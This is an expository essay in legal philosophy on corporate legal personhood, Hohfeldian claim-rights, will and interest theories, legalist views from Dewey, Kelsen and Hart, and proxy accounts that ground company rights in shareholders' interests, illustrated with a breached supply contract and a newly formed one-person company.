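# Corporate rights and whether legal persons without feelings have interests of their own

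## Legal persons, rights and interests

A legal person is anything that the law treats as able to hold rights or bear duties in its own name. Human beings, whom lawyers call natural persons, are legal persons, and so are companies, universities, states and foundations. A company feels nothing, but it can own a warehouse, sue a customer and owe tax, and it can go on doing so for a century while its shareholders, directors and staff come and go. Lawyers and philosophers have long disagreed about whether the rights of such bodies are justified by the organization's own good, the good of the people behind it, the good of outsiders, or only the law's decision to grant them. Interest in this disagreement has revived as campaigners and scholars have recently proposed legal personhood for animals, rivers and AI systems.

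Organizations held legal rights before there was a theory of legal persons. According to Kurki's *Legal Personhood* (2023), the first Roman corporations were public bodies such as cities, which owned property and made contracts in their own name. Medieval monks could not own property but their monasteries could, and Pope Innocent IV declared such bodies to be fictional persons. The first recognizably modern business corporations were the English and Dutch East India Companies, founded in 1600 and 1602, whose investors held shares in a joint stock. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they put in but are not liable for the company's debts. Scholars disagree about when this rule began. Some date it to those first companies, others only to the 1850s or even the 1930s.

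The word "natural" can mislead, because the law has not always treated every human being as a full legal person. Slaveholding societies denied enslaved people most of the status of a person, and under the English doctrine of coverture a married woman's legal identity largely merged into her husband's. An infant today is a natural person who can own a house, though a guardian has to manage it. Kurki calls this passive legal personhood, in contrast to the active kind, which lets an adult sign contracts and makes them liable for wrongs. He also thinks legal personhood consists of a large bundle of rights and duties, so a single right is not enough. Companies hold nearly the whole bundle, so they count as legal persons whether or not he is right about this.

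Most organizations have members. A member is a person who belongs to a legal person and usually shares in its control or assets, as a shareholder or club member does. Some legal persons, especially foundations, have no members.

### Claims and duties

In everyday speech, "right" covers several different legal relations, which the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913). A right in the strict sense, for which he suggested the word "claim", always comes paired with someone else's duty. X's right that Y stay off X's land and Y's duty toward X to stay off are the same relation, described from each side. Kramer, in *Legal Rights and Moral Rights* (2025), restates the pairing as a strict logical equivalence, so that John has a claim that Mary pay him £100 if and only if Mary owes John a duty to pay him £100. Philosophers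 now usually call this relation a "claim-right".

Three other relations are also called rights. A privilege, or liberty, is the absence of a duty to refrain. In Hohfeld's example, the owners of a shrimp salad tell someone that he may eat it if he can, but they do not promise to leave him alone. He has a privilege to eat the salad but no claim against interference, so an owner who holds on to the dish does not violate his rights. A power is an ability to change legal relations, and an immunity is protection against someone else changing them. Most legal rights combine several such relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Legal Rights* gives the example of a creditor, who has a claim to payment, a privilege to collect or not to collect, a power to forgive the debt, and an immunity against other private parties cancelling it. The entry also breaks freedom of speech down into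 claims, privileges and immunities against the legislature. The question of whether a company "has" free speech may therefore have a different answer for each component.

Claim-rights raise the puzzle about organizations most sharply, because the corresponding duty is owed to someone. A rich person may have a duty to give to charity without owing it to anyone in particular, so neglecting it would be wrong but would not wrong anyone. By contrast, a debtor who refuses to pay wrongs the creditor. When the creditor is a company, it is natural to ask who has been wronged.

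### Control and benefit

Two competing theories explain what it is to hold a claim-right. Suppose Maria owes Ali money. Will theorists hold that Ali has a right because he controls Maria's duty and can either insist on payment or let her off. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's phrase for someone with this control is "a small scale sovereign" over that part of the other person's conduct. Interest theorists hold that Ali has a right because the duty serves his good, since receiving money is normally good for people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Rights*, Joseph Raz's version of the interest theory, the most cited, says that someone has a right if he is capable of having rights and if, other things being equal, some aspect of his well-being is reason enough to put others under a duty.

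Both theories have awkward cases. If rights are a matter of control, infants and comatose adults have none, and no one has a right they cannot waive, such as the right against enslavement. If rights are a matter of benefit, it is hard to explain why a woman has no right that the lottery pay out on her husband's winning ticket, though she would benefit greatly, or why a judge has the power to sentence, which is not based on the judge's own benefit.

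A company passes the will theorist's test fairly easily. Its board can demand a debt, sue for it, settle for half or write it off, under rules that make the decision the company's own. The philosophers Philip Pettit and Adina Preda have argued that an organization with a coherent procedure for collective decisions has at least a thin kind of agency, distinct from that of its members. Wright, in *Why Moral Rights of Free Speech for Business Corporations Cannot Be Justified*, accepts that this is enough to make a company capable of holding rights.

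An infant plainly has a good of its own but cannot control anyone's duties. This is nearly the reverse of a company, which controls duties easily but has no obvious good of its own. One might object that a guardian can collect debts owed to a child without the child being in control, so the directors' choices should not count as the company's either. The best reply is probably that a child has a mind, present or future, which the guardian's choice bypasses, whereas a company has no way of deciding except through its directors. This will not convince someone who thinks that only the directors decide anything.

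The interest test is harder to pass. An interest here is something that makes its bearer better or worse off, and many philosophers tie this to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Mansell, Ferguson and colleagues summarize one such view, Jon Garthoff's, in *Rethinking Corporate Agency in Business, Philosophy and Law*. Garthoff accepts that companies have moral obligations, since they can deliberate and act as groups. But they lack phenomenal consciousness, meaning they have no experiences at all, so in his view nothing is morally due to them for their own sake. He concludes that they are unsuitable holders of constitutional rights.

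Even if a company has interests, they must be weighty enough to bind other people. Wright argues that on John Stuart Mill's account they are not. Mill based moral rights on the interest in personal security, which he thought people feel with an intensity unlike anything else, and a company threatened with dissolution feels no alarm. The argument shows that companies lack this interest, but they may still have others. It also concerns moral rights to free speech, which are very different from a legal claim to payment of an invoice.

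She has a parallel argument against companies on the will theory. Following Kant, she holds that only beings with bodily powers of their own have an innate right to freedom, and a company has no body except those of its members. This argument seems to extend far beyond speech. As she describes Kant's view, innate freedom is also the foundation of property and contract rights, so a company without it would appear to have no moral title of its own to its warehouse either. Perhaps that is right, and companies hold such things only on behalf of people.

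Kramer's version of the interest theory sets a weaker condition than Raz's. The duty must protect some aspect of the right-holder's situation that is typically beneficial, but that benefit need not be the reason for imposing the duty. A company that receives what a debtor owes it is in a stronger financial position, but it remains open whether this makes the company better off in the way that Ali is.

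### Theories of the corporation

Nineteenth-century jurists approached the matter from the other end, by asking what a corporation is. Surveys of their answers usually list three.

The fiction theory is most closely associated with the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny. He thought that only human beings are real persons, because only they have the inner freedom that personhood requires. In his view, the law treats a corporation as a person for limited purposes, although it is not one. Writers often group this theory with the concession theory, which holds that a corporation exists because of a grant from the state. Either theory naturally leads to the conclusion that a corporation has only the rights the law has given it.

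On the aggregate theory, a corporation is a number of individuals who have come together, and its interests are really theirs. This tends to support a longer list of corporate rights, since people do not obviously lose their rights by pooling their money. The theory fits a small partnership better than a listed company whose shareholders have never met. In *The Legal Nature of the Corporations* (preface dated 1896), Ernst Freund noted that people feel a group's rights do not belong to its members in the way that their individual rights do, and so come to recognize the group as a separate holder of rights. Defenders of the aggregate theory also have to explain this intuition.

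Real-entity theorists accept that intuition. Otto von Gierke in Germany held that the law recognizes organized groups rather than creating them, because they already exist and have wills of their own. The historian F. W. Maitland brought Gierke's ideas to English readers. The theory is most plausible for old universities and churches and least plausible for a shell company that a tax adviser has just set up.

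These theories conflict less than they seem to, partly because "corporation" has two meanings. Kurki gives the example of Mary, a vet who sets up a one-person company, Mary Inc., to keep her business debts separate from her private ones. Mary gains a second set of rights and duties under which to act, but no new group comes into being. The fiction theory describes this case rather well. The real-entity theory is better suited to a university, which is an organized body of people to which the law has attached such a set of rights and duties.

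### Three questions

Arguments about corporate rights often conflate three separate questions: whether something is a legal person, which rights it holds, and for whose sake it holds them.

Whether something is a legal person, which rights it has and whether it has interests are separate questions. Canon lawyers agreed that a monastery was a kind of person and could own assets, but the rules on excommunication did not apply to it. An infant and an adult are equally legal persons, but only the adult can sell the family house. Being a legal person means being able to hold some rights, but one still has to check which.

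A further question is for whose sake legal personhood is granted. Kurki distinguishes intrinsic reasons for granting it, which concern what the entity itself deserves, from instrumental reasons, which cover everything else, such as the economic advantages of having companies. The law may be the same in both cases. He also points out that the classic theories can be combined, because they can answer different questions. One can agree with Gierke that corporations really exist as collectives and still hold that any constitutional rights they have must rest on those of their shareholders. So even if the real-entity theory is correct, it does not settle what justifies corporate rights.

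### A broken contract

Suppose a supplier fails to deliver parts under a contract and the buyer, a company, loses 100,000 euros. The company has two shareholders, Anna and Bruno, who each own half the shares.

The claim belongs to the company. The company was the party to the contract, so the supplier owed the duty to it, and in Hohfeld's terms having a claim just means being owed a duty. Anna ordinarily cannot sue for her half, and as a shareholder she has no more power to forgive the supplier than a stranger has.

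It is less clear who is poorer. The company's books show a loss of 100,000 euros. If the company is solvent and a buyer would value the shares at its net assets, Anna and Bruno have each lost about 50,000. The total loss is 100,000 euros, not 200,000, because the same loss appears in both the company's accounts and the value of the shares. If the supplier pays the company 100,000 euros in damages, the company's assets and the value of the shares both recover.

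Suppose instead that the company was already failing, with assets of 300,000 euros and debts of 500,000. The breach doesn't affect the value of the shares, which were already worthless, and limited liability protects Anna and Bruno from the shortfall. Leaving aside the costs of the insolvency, the creditors now have 200,000 euros to divide instead of 300,000, so they bear the whole loss. Or suppose that the company is healthy but Anna and Bruno sell their shares after the breach, at a price that assumes the supplier will never pay. If the supplier does pay, the buyers get the gain.

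| Version of the case | Who holds the claim | Who, apart from the company, gains if the supplier pays |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent company | The company | Anna and Bruno |
| Insolvent company | The company | The creditors |
| Shares sold after the breach | The company | The new shareholders |

The claim's holder, the supplier's duty and the sum are the same in every case, but different people stand to gain each time. We therefore cannot tell whose good the claim serves, or whether it needs to serve anyone's, just from knowing who legally holds it.

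There are four main positions on how a corporation's legal personhood and rights relate to interests. On the formal account, legal personhood is a legal device that doesn't presuppose that whatever has it has interests. Those who hold this view are called legalists, and they can cite Hans Kelsen, H. L. A. Hart and John Dewey in support. On the proxy account, only the interests or rights of a corporation's members can justify its rights. On the own-interest account, an organization has interests distinct from its members', and these can justify its rights. Many who are drawn to this view think of companies as group agents, whose decision procedures give them goals and judgments that can differ from those of their members. On the third-party account, a corporation's right is justified by the interests of outsiders, such as the audience for its speech or the customers who rely on its contracts.

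Third parties' interests are also used to justify the rights of human beings. Raz held that a journalist's right to protect his sources rests on the public's interest in an independent press, because the journalist's own interest would be too slight to impose a duty on anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Frances Kamm's objection that if the right depends on the public's interest, the journalist's interest is not sufficient to ground the duty and so fails Raz's own test for a right. The difficulty is greater for companies, because it is disputed whether they have any interests of their own for the public interest to supplement.

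Some of these positions are compatible. A legalist about what it takes to be a legal person can also hold that legislators should create such persons only when members or outsiders benefit. The proxy and own-interest accounts are harder to reconcile, but when a solvent company loses money, the choice between them makes no practical difference, since both support paying the company 100,000 euros. If the buyer of the parts is a foundation, the supplier owes the same sum, but there are no members like Anna and Bruno. A proxy theorist then has to find someone else whose interests the claim protects, or concede that the claim rests on something other than the interests of members.

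## Legal personhood as a formal device

A legalist can easily explain the case of the foundation that never received its parts. Contract law gives the buyer a claim, and the foundation was the buyer, so it has the claim. Whether anyone is better off when the supplier pays is a policy question that lawyers can take up separately.

This answer relies on the theory that a legal person is simply a subject of legal rights or duties, so almost anything could be one. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) calls this the orthodox theory and describes it as dominant. John Dewey, Hans Kelsen and H. L. A. Hart gave well-known but different arguments for views of this kind.

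### Dewey, Kelsen and Hart

Dewey, an American philosopher, argued in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926) that in law "person" means whatever the law makes it mean. He suggested using it as a synonym for "right-and-duty-bearing unit", Maitland's description of a corporation. Calling a company a person would then mean only that it has the rights and duties the courts find it to have. On this view, objecting that a company lacks a mind confuses the legal sense of "person" with the ordinary one.

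One of Dewey's examples concerns married women, who could not make contracts at common law. He imagined several of them forming a corporation, and doubted that anyone would infer that the corporation could not make contracts either, even someone who thought it was only the sum of its members. If he was right, the corporation's capacity to contract must come from the rules about corporations, since its members had no such capacity themselves.

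Dewey also argued from history. Some writers had attributed real personality to groups such as trade unions to make them liable for damages, and others to strengthen them against outside control. Among opponents of group personality, some wanted to make collective bargaining harder and others wanted to shield union property from lawsuits. Dewey concluded that lawyers should settle the concrete rights and burdens in dispute before they bring in the idea of personality. His examples show that theories of the corporation have constrained lawyers very little, although one of those theories might still be true.

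Kelsen, an Austrian jurist, also applied the formal view to human beings. He regarded "man" as a concept of biology and "person" as a concept of jurisprudence. He defined the legal person as "the unity of a complex of legal obligations and rights", in a passage Grear quotes in *Law's Entities*. On this definition, a human being is not strictly a legal person. The legal person is the set of norms that apply to that human being, and a company is another such set. When a company owes money, the general law determines what must be done, and the company's constitution determines which human being must do it. If the treasurer makes the payment, the law imputes the act to the company. For Kelsen, the company is only the common point to which the law imputes such acts. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, likewise compares the legal subject to an avatar that lets a human being or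 some other entity play a role in law.

In his 1953 Oxford inaugural lecture, published the following year as "Definition and Theory in Jurisprudence", Hart remarked that many people thought the controversy over corporate personality was dead. He thought it had arisen from a badly worded question. "What is a corporation?" sounds like a request to identify the thing that the word names. According to the traditional theories, that thing is a fiction, a collection of members or a group with a will of its own.

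Hart compared words such as "company" with "trick" in a card game. To explain "trick", one has to take a whole sentence, such as "she has taken a trick", and say under which rules and in what circumstances it is true. Examining the cards on the table is not enough. The sentence "the company owes White £10" should be explained in the same way. It is true if a legal system has rules for forming companies, those rules authorize certain people to act for them, and one of those people has done something that counts as incurring the debt. This method also replaces the old puzzle of how a mindless company could intend to deceive anyone with the question of whether courts should treat an officer's intention as the company's. A theory of what companies are will not answer that question.

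In *Who are Law's Persons?*, Naffine (2003) writes that jurists in this tradition treat the person as a "formal, abstract, but nonetheless highly convenient device of law". Others, she notes, think law's person should resemble a being with a soul, a human nature or the capacity for reason. In *Law's meaning of life*, Naffine (2009) calls the two camps "legalists" and "realists".

### The argument in steps

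The legalists' case can be put as follows:

1. The law can attach rights and duties to anything it can name.
2. To give them effect, it needs a representative to act for the bearer and rules that say whose acts count as the bearer's.
3. Neither naming a bearer nor supplying a representative and rules of attribution requires the bearer to have a good of its own.
4. Therefore something can be a legal person without having any interests.

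The argument assumes that being a legal person means only bearing rights and duties. It also gives lawmakers great freedom. *Can Nature Hold Rights?* quotes Natalie Stoljar's description of legal persons as "stipulated as such or defined into existence".

Kurki tests this freedom on a sip of coffee that he took at 5.35 pm on 26 June 2022. He finds it hard to see what a statute making the sip a legal person would mean. Such a statute might set up a fund in the sip's name and appoint someone to sue for it, but then its legal effects would come entirely from the fund and its rules, with the sip supplying only a name. Kelsen could accept this, since he thought a legal person was nothing more than the rules. Kurki calls such a set of rights and duties a "legal platform" and reserves "legal person" for an entity that has the status of one. Some of the disagreement about whether just anything can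 be a legal person therefore comes from using the term in these two senses.

Dewey defined legal subjects by their consequences, as things that act differently, or have different effects, depending on which rights and duties they have. He thought this excluded molecules and trees, because they would behave in the same way with or without rights. This limit looks unstable, because a company changes its behaviour only because its directors change theirs. If the conduct of representatives counts for the company, it should presumably count for a tree with a guardian who can sue, and such a tree may survive when trees around it are felled.

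### Ships, idols and a new company

Courts have given legal positions to some unlikely things. In maritime law, a claimant can often sue a ship itself. The captain of the *Malek Adhel*, an armed American brig, used it to attack other vessels without its owners' knowledge. In 1844 the US Supreme Court declared the ship forfeit, treating it as the offender regardless of the owners' conduct, but returned the cargo to them. Justice Joseph Story gave the practical reason that seizing the vessel might be the only adequate way to suppress the wrong or compensate the victims.

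The example of the ship supports the legalist's view, since nobody supposed that the brig had a good of its own. But a ship mostly bears liabilities. It does not own its cargo or collect the freight, so the example is weak evidence on whether rights can exist without interests. Lawyers can also avoid personifying the ship. In *The Indian Grace (No 2)*, decided in 1997, the House of Lords treated the ship's owners as the real defendants.

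Hindu idols are a better test, because they hold property. In *Pramatha Nath Mullick v Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925), members of a Calcutta family disagreed about whether one of them could move the household idol to his own home for his turn of worship. The Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for India, held that the idol was a juristic entity that could sue and be sued through its manager. It said that the idol's will about its location should be respected, and sent the case back so that a disinterested person could represent the idol.

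For a worshipper, the deity may well have a will and interests, in which case the idol is no counterexample to the view that legal persons need them. But judges could apply these rules without sharing that belief. The Supreme Court of India took a more secular approach in its 2019 Ayodhya judgment, basing the idol's legal personality on the pious purpose for which donors give property. The court refused to extend personality to the land that devotees revere as the god Ram's birthplace, partly because doing so would defeat other people's claims to it. It therefore looked to donors, worshippers and rival claimants when deciding how far to extend legal personality.

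Kurki discusses a sacred rock with priests who interpret its will. He accepts that someone describing the priests' duties from inside the system may have to assume that the rock has a will. An outside observer who thinks rocks have no souls can still deny that the rock is a legal person. This seems right about the rock, but if the rock owns land under the system, the observer has to say who owns the land instead. The priests may only manage it, and the worshippers may have no power to sell it, so neither group is clearly the owner.

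Under the UK Companies Act 2006, one person can form a company with a single £1 share. Suppose Dana does this on a Monday and becomes the only director. If she signed a lease in the company's name the day before, she is personally bound by it unless the parties agreed otherwise, because the company did not yet exist. On Monday afternoon, she can sign for the company and bind only the company. If she has not yet paid for her share, she owes the company £1.

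The company's first claim may therefore be against its only member. It has no staff, no customers and no plans apart from Dana's, so there is hardly an organization whose good the claim could serve. The claim doesn't obviously serve Dana either, who has to pay. Future creditors might benefit, but there are none yet. The legalist can explain the debt completely by citing the statute, the registration and the unpaid share. This is probably the strongest of the three cases for the formal account, since it involves a familiar kind of claim-right and no disputed theology.

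### Animals, infants and the bundle theory

Kurki mainly objects that the orthodox theory puts the boundary of legal personhood in the wrong place. Under one common version, whatever holds rights or duties is a legal person. On the interest theory, laws against cruelty plausibly give animals rights, which would already make them legal persons, though most lawyers classify them as non-persons. Another version requires both rights and duties. A New York court relied on it in 2014 to deny personhood to chimpanzees, but it also excludes infants, who bear no duties. Kurki's *Why Things Can Hold Rights* adds that the interest theory would make foetuses legal persons, while the will theory would deny newborn babies rights and therefore personhood.

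Legalists could adopt a third version, common in civil-law countries, which defines a legal person as anything with the capacity to hold rights or bear duties. Kurki replies that this definition fits little outside private law. To protect someone from murder, a legislature only has to prohibit killing them, without first declaring that they can hold rights under criminal law. He imagines a woman, Solveig, who can own property and make contracts but whom anyone may hit or kill with impunity. It would be strange to call her a legal person just because she has the capacity for private-law rights.

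Kurki's bundle theory divides personhood into separate incidents. The passive ones include protection of life and liberty, standing in court and immunity from being owned, and the active ones include criminal liability. No single incident is essential, and no exact number of them makes something a person. Kurki can therefore describe an enslaved person in the antebellum United States, who was criminally liable but lacked most other incidents, as a person for some limited purposes. A company falls short of the full bundle because it has no body to protect and because, as Naffine points out, people can buy and sell it as property even though it also does business as a person.

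Treating legal personhood as a bundle makes its boundary vaguer. Raffael Fasel has proposed keeping a simple definition but counting only fundamental rights, so that minor protections would not make every farm animal a person. Kurki himself suggests a compromise in which anything with rights or duties is a "legal subject", but only something with enough of the bundle is a "legal person".

A legalist can accept all this and give up little. If a statute can let a company without interests own a warehouse, it can also let that company sue and make contracts. The bundle theory corrects the orthodox account of how much a legal person must have, but does not by itself show that a legal person must have a good of its own.

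Kurki argues separately that conferring legal personhood on something presupposes at least ascribing interests to it. He limits the possible candidates mainly to sentient beings and group agents, with AI systems as a possible third case. Legal positivists, who hold that the content of law does not depend on its moral merits, may object that a legislature can make anything a person. Kurki answers that a statute can be valid even if it misdescribes its own effect. An act that declares a river to be a person may be valid law, but scholars may still conclude that it does something other than make the river a legal person.

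This answer is fair, but it makes the dispute less about law. Kurki and Kelsen could agree on every right and duty of Dana's new company, yet Kurki could say that Dana has acquired a second platform, while Kelsen would say that a new legal person exists.

### Rights that protect nobody

Interest theorists also object that a right is pointless if it protects nobody's good. A law could give a pebble on Brighton beach a claim to stay where it is and appoint a warden to sue anyone who moves it. A court would not know how to measure the pebble's loss, and the warden would not know what to spend the damages on. The legislature could make the scheme work by fixing damages at £50 and paying them into a beach fund, but no one would have a reason to want it.

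So the objection shows that such a right would be pointless, not that it would be impossible. It also doesn't apply to most real cases, where the right benefits someone, even if not the bearer. An idol's property rights protect worship that people care about, and the liability of ships helps injured claimants get paid.

An interest theorist may then say that those people are the real right-holders. In the case of the undelivered parts, the right would belong to Anna and Bruno if the company was solvent and to the creditors if it was not, although none of them could release the supplier. It seems simpler to say that the company holds the claim either way.

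### Raz's exemption for artificial persons

Raz's version of the interest theory allows for corporate rights. His definition covers only those capable of having rights. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he holds that an individual has this capacity if and only if either his well-being is of ultimate value, meaning roughly that it matters for its own sake, or he is an "artificial person", such as a corporation.

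Kurki reports that Raz denies rights to animals because he thinks they lack ultimate value. On this view, a dog in pain cannot hold a right, but Dana's company can hold one on its first afternoon, because a company does not need ultimate value to have rights. This looks very much like the legalist's point, since nothing seems to distinguish the company except that the law has made it a person.

However, the exemption covers only the capacity to hold rights. Under Raz's definition, a right must still rest on an aspect of the holder's well-being, with no exception for companies. A company would therefore need some well-being, and that well-being would have to justify a duty even though it has no ultimate value. Presumably its importance would derive from the people whom the company serves. But then Kamm's objection about the journalist would apply, since the company's own interest would not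 be enough to justify the duty.

Raz therefore concedes that something can hold rights without mattering for its own sake, but he still requires it to have interests. That position is doubtful. If he had claimed that registered companies have well-being, he would have needed to explain what it consists in. If he meant only that legal systems give companies rights, his definition does not fit those rights, and the legalist explains them better. The second reading seems more natural for a company like Dana's, though perhaps not for an old university.

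### Reasons to grant rights

The formal account explains convincingly how a company can hold a right, but gives no reason why it should. In *Byrn v New York City Health & Hospitals Corp.* (1972), New York's highest court declined to treat foetuses as constitutional persons. According to a passage Liebman quotes, it held that legal personality was not a question of "biological or 'natural' correspondence". The natural-law philosopher John Finnis thinks Kelsen misled the court. He argues that law exists for the sake of persons, so judges should begin with a just account of who the persons are.

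A legalist can reply that the theory was never meant to provide what Finnis asks of it. One can accept Kelsen's analysis and believe that the court decided rightly or wrongly, because the analysis does not determine who deserves protection or who should be refused personhood. Liebman argues that the Idaho and Utah statutes that rule out personhood for AI systems and animals conflict with the orthodox theory, but a legislature that is free to confer a status is presumably also free to withhold it.

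Grear reports Naffine's criticism that legalists tend to stop theorizing just where the subject becomes most interesting. Suppose a legislator wants to know whether companies should have a right to privacy. Hart and Kelsen can help her draft the bill by making her specify who may sue, whose secrets count as the company's and what a court may award, but they cannot help her decide whether to vote for it. The jurist Alexander Nekam came closer to the issue when he described a legal subject as any unit, such as a plant, a spirit or a group, that people consider important enough to protect. People who consider a company that important must have a reason, which the formal account does not supply.

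## Corporate rights held on behalf of members

A legislator looking for a reason to give companies a right to privacy will probably think first of their owners. On the proxy account, a corporation should have a right if and only if the rights or interests of its members justify it. Strictly, this rules out justifying a right by the interests of outsiders, such as customers and listeners, or by the organization's own good, though many writers close to the proxy account count outsiders too.

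### Sums, new rights and tools

Proxy theorists could mean several things. On the sum version, a corporation's right is simply its members' rights added together. When the supplier owes the company 100,000 euros, he owes Anna 50,000 and Bruno 50,000. Anna should then be able to waive her half, but the law does not allow this. The sum version fits what the philosopher Peter French called an aggregate, such as the people at a bus stop. French contrasted aggregates with organizations that have offices and decision procedures and remain the same when one person leaves and another joins. He denied that one could fully divide an organization's rights among its members.

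On the new-right version, the corporation has a right that no member has separately, but the members' interests are the reason for it. Anna never had a contract with the supplier, but she and Bruno benefit from a rule that lets their company make and enforce contracts.

On the tool version, the members already have the right and use the corporation to exercise it, much as a client speaks in court through a lawyer. Anna and Bruno are each free to publish their opinions and might do so through the company. The company may then do only what they had a right to do and have authorized it to do. This account is more plausible for speech and worship than for contracts. Dewey's corporation of married women could make contracts although none of its members could, so its right can't have been one they already had or the sum of their rights.

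### Value individualism

Many proxy theorists start from value individualism, the view that "only lives of individual human beings have ultimate value" (Michael Hartney, quoted by Peter Jones in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*). A value individualist can accept that organizations exist, make decisions and matter enormously to people, but denies that an organization's flourishing has any value apart from what it does for individuals.

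Hartney's conclusion that groups cannot have moral rights depends on the further premise that only something of ultimate value can hold a moral right. Raz (1988), in *The Nature of Rights*, a chapter of *The Morality of Freedom*, rejects this premise for corporations. He writes that the need to protect corporations' interests justifies all their rights, but that these interests are "merely of instrumental value". So he thinks companies have interests, whatever these consist in. In his view, a company's interest justifies the supplier's duty, and people's interests explain why the company's interest is worth protecting. Raz doesn't say that these people have to be members, and he compares the case to that of a journalist, whose sources the law protects for the public's sake.

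Christian List and Philip Pettit are also value individualists, though they count sentient animals as well as human beings. They think groups should have rights, but only rights that benefit individuals inside or outside the group. Because organizations can be much more powerful than people, List and Pettit would give them fewer rights than people have, without reducing their responsibilities.

Value individualism is therefore not enough to establish the proxy account, because it doesn't specify which individuals count. A proxy theorist has to explain why shareholders count and customers do not. The money shareholders put up may not be enough of an explanation, since employees may have put in twenty years of work and usually aren't members.

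Some philosophers reject value individualism. Seymour (2025), in *Individual and Collective Rights*, complains that for Raz and Jones it works like "a religious principle", and prefers John Rawls's treatment of peoples as corporate bodies. Miodrag Jovanović argues that some groups have a value that does not depend on what they do for their members. However, he means national, ethnic, linguistic and religious groups, and explicitly excludes business corporations and trade unions. Even if he is right, a company would need another justification for its rights.

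### Rights held jointly and rights held as a unit

A group right belongs to the group, but people also hold some rights individually because they belong to a group. *Group rights and shared interests* gives parental leave and the rights of asylum-seekers as examples of such individual rights. A shareholder's vote is similar. Jones distinguishes two ways of understanding how a right can belong to a group.

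On what he calls the corporate conception, the group holds the right as a single unit with a moral standing of its own. On the collective conception, the members hold the right jointly, and the only moral standing involved is theirs. "Corporate" here does not refer specifically to business, since a nation could also hold a right in this way.

Jones illustrates joint rights with a city whose traffic endangers pedestrians. One pedestrian's interest in safety is not enough to oblige the city to build a network of walkways, but the interests of all the pedestrians together may be enough. If so, they have a right together that none of them has alone, which means the joint right is not a sum of individual rights.

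Raz gave the best-known account of joint rights. A collective right exists, on his view, when three conditions hold:

1. An interest of human beings justifies holding someone to a duty.
2. People have this interest as members of a group, it is an interest in a public good, and the right is a right to that good.
3. No single member's interest in the good would be enough to justify the duty.

A public good, in this sense, is available to every member, and one member can enjoy it without leaving less for the others. A congregation's right to worship together fits the conditions well, but the company's claim against the supplier does not. Money is not a public good for Anna and Bruno, since a euro paid to her is a euro he cannot have. And if Anna had made the contract herself, her interest in 50,000 euros would be enough to justify a duty to pay her. Jones doubts that the members need to form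 a group in any way other than by sharing the interest, but relaxing that requirement wouldn't make the company's claim fit. Raz did not design the conditions for companies, which he treats separately as artificial persons.

A proxy theorist can avoid the problem by separating the holder of a right from the people whose interests justify it. Jones's two conceptions each cover both the holder and the justification. But the law can make the company the sole holder of a claim, as the legalists say, even if such claims are justified by what they do for shareholders. Jones himself allows that violating a right the law has given a group may wrong the group morally as well as legally.

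Lovett and Riedener (2021), in *Group agents and moral status*, suggest another interest that could justify corporate rights. They observe that we can owe it to an organization to keep a promise or show gratitude, although no organization has a right to vote or a right to life. They explain this by individuals' interest in taking part in successful collective action. This is persuasive for an orchestra, but someone who owns shares through a savings plan and could not name the companies hardly takes part in what those companies do. A company's engineers do take part, so the proposal may justify corporate rights through employees more easily than through members.

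### Dan-Cohen's classification

In *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* (1986), the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen took a broader view of whom an organization can hold rights for. He sorted rights by what justifies them. Some protect a person's autonomy, or freedom to run her own life, and they hold even when society would gain somewhat by overriding them. Others are justified by utility, meaning that people in general are better off if the law recognizes them. He also separated original rights, which a holder has for its own sake, from derivative rights, which it has in order to protect someone else.

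An organization can hold rights based on utility. A company's claim to payment, for example, could rest on the general usefulness of enforceable contracts. An organization cannot have an original autonomy right, one based on its own autonomy, but it can hold an autonomy right derivatively if individuals would be less free without that right. A church's right to choose its ministers could rest in this way on the religious freedom of its congregation.

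Dan-Cohen's reason for the denial is that respect for autonomy is respect for persons. We let a man waste his savings on a hopeless restaurant because it is his life. A company has no life of its own to lead, and is more like a complicated machine people built for certain purposes. Dan-Cohen illustrated the point with the story of the Personless Corporation, which Reyes (2021) retells. The sociologist Philip Selznick described Dan-Cohen's book as an argument for treating organizations "as instruments rather than as persons". Even if companies make decisions, the ability to reach a decision does not by itself give others a reason to respect it. Dan-Cohen can therefore accept that organizations decide things while denying that overriding their decisions disrespects anyone.

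The classification of a corporate right affects how easily legislators can justify restricting it. If a company's freedom to advertise rests only on utility, they need to show only that the public gains on balance from the restriction, but they need a much stronger justification if the freedom protects the autonomy of individuals. Those individuals could be readers or employees as well as members, so Dan-Cohen's theory is wider than the proxy account. A strict proxy theorist would have to reject even a useful corporate right if the members gained nothing from it.

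### Members who come and go

Shares in a large listed company change hands all day. If the shareholders jointly held the company's claim against a supplier, the supplier's creditors would change every time a new investor bought shares. Dwight Newman raises this objection to joint rights in general. Jones replies that a change of members may not matter much for a linguistic or religious group, as long as newcomers have roughly the same interests as the people they replace. This reply is less satisfactory for a debt, because a debtor needs to know whom to pay.

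The proxy theorist can do better by saying that the company holds the claim throughout and that the claim serves whoever owns the shares at the time. Raz makes a related point about human beings. Someone can have rights over a house they own even if it is more trouble than it is worth. People have rights because they have certain general characteristics, and those rights serve their interests as people with those characteristics, even if not their interests overall. In the same way, corporate claims serve shareholders as shareholders. Even those who sell early get a better price because the law enforces such claims.

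The account then has trouble explaining who has been wronged. If Anna and Bruno sell their shares cheaply after the breach and the supplier then pays, the buyers benefit. A proxy theorist can say that the general rule benefits shareholders over time, but not that this payment compensates the members whom the breach harmed.

### Shareholders that are funds

Many shareholders are pension funds, insurers and other companies rather than human beings. If a company's rights rest on its members' interests, and a member is itself a legal person, we have to ask whose interests that member's rights rest on. The obvious reply is to follow the chain of members until it reaches people.

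Suppose a pension fund owns a tenth of the company that lost 100,000 euros, and 200,000 savers have equal stakes in the fund. The fund's share of the loss is 10,000 euros, or five cents per saver. A loss of five cents would hardly justify imposing a duty on anyone, but the savers' interests taken together might. In this respect the case fits Raz's third condition better than Anna's 50,000 euros did.

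However, the savers are not members of the company. The proxy theorist has to extend the account to the people on whose behalf members hold their shares, much as German constitutional lawyers look through a legal person to the human beings behind it. It isn't always clear who these people are. If the pension scheme promises fixed pensions, a gain may mainly reduce what the employer has to pay in, and the employer is another company with its own shareholders. Two companies can also own shares in each other.

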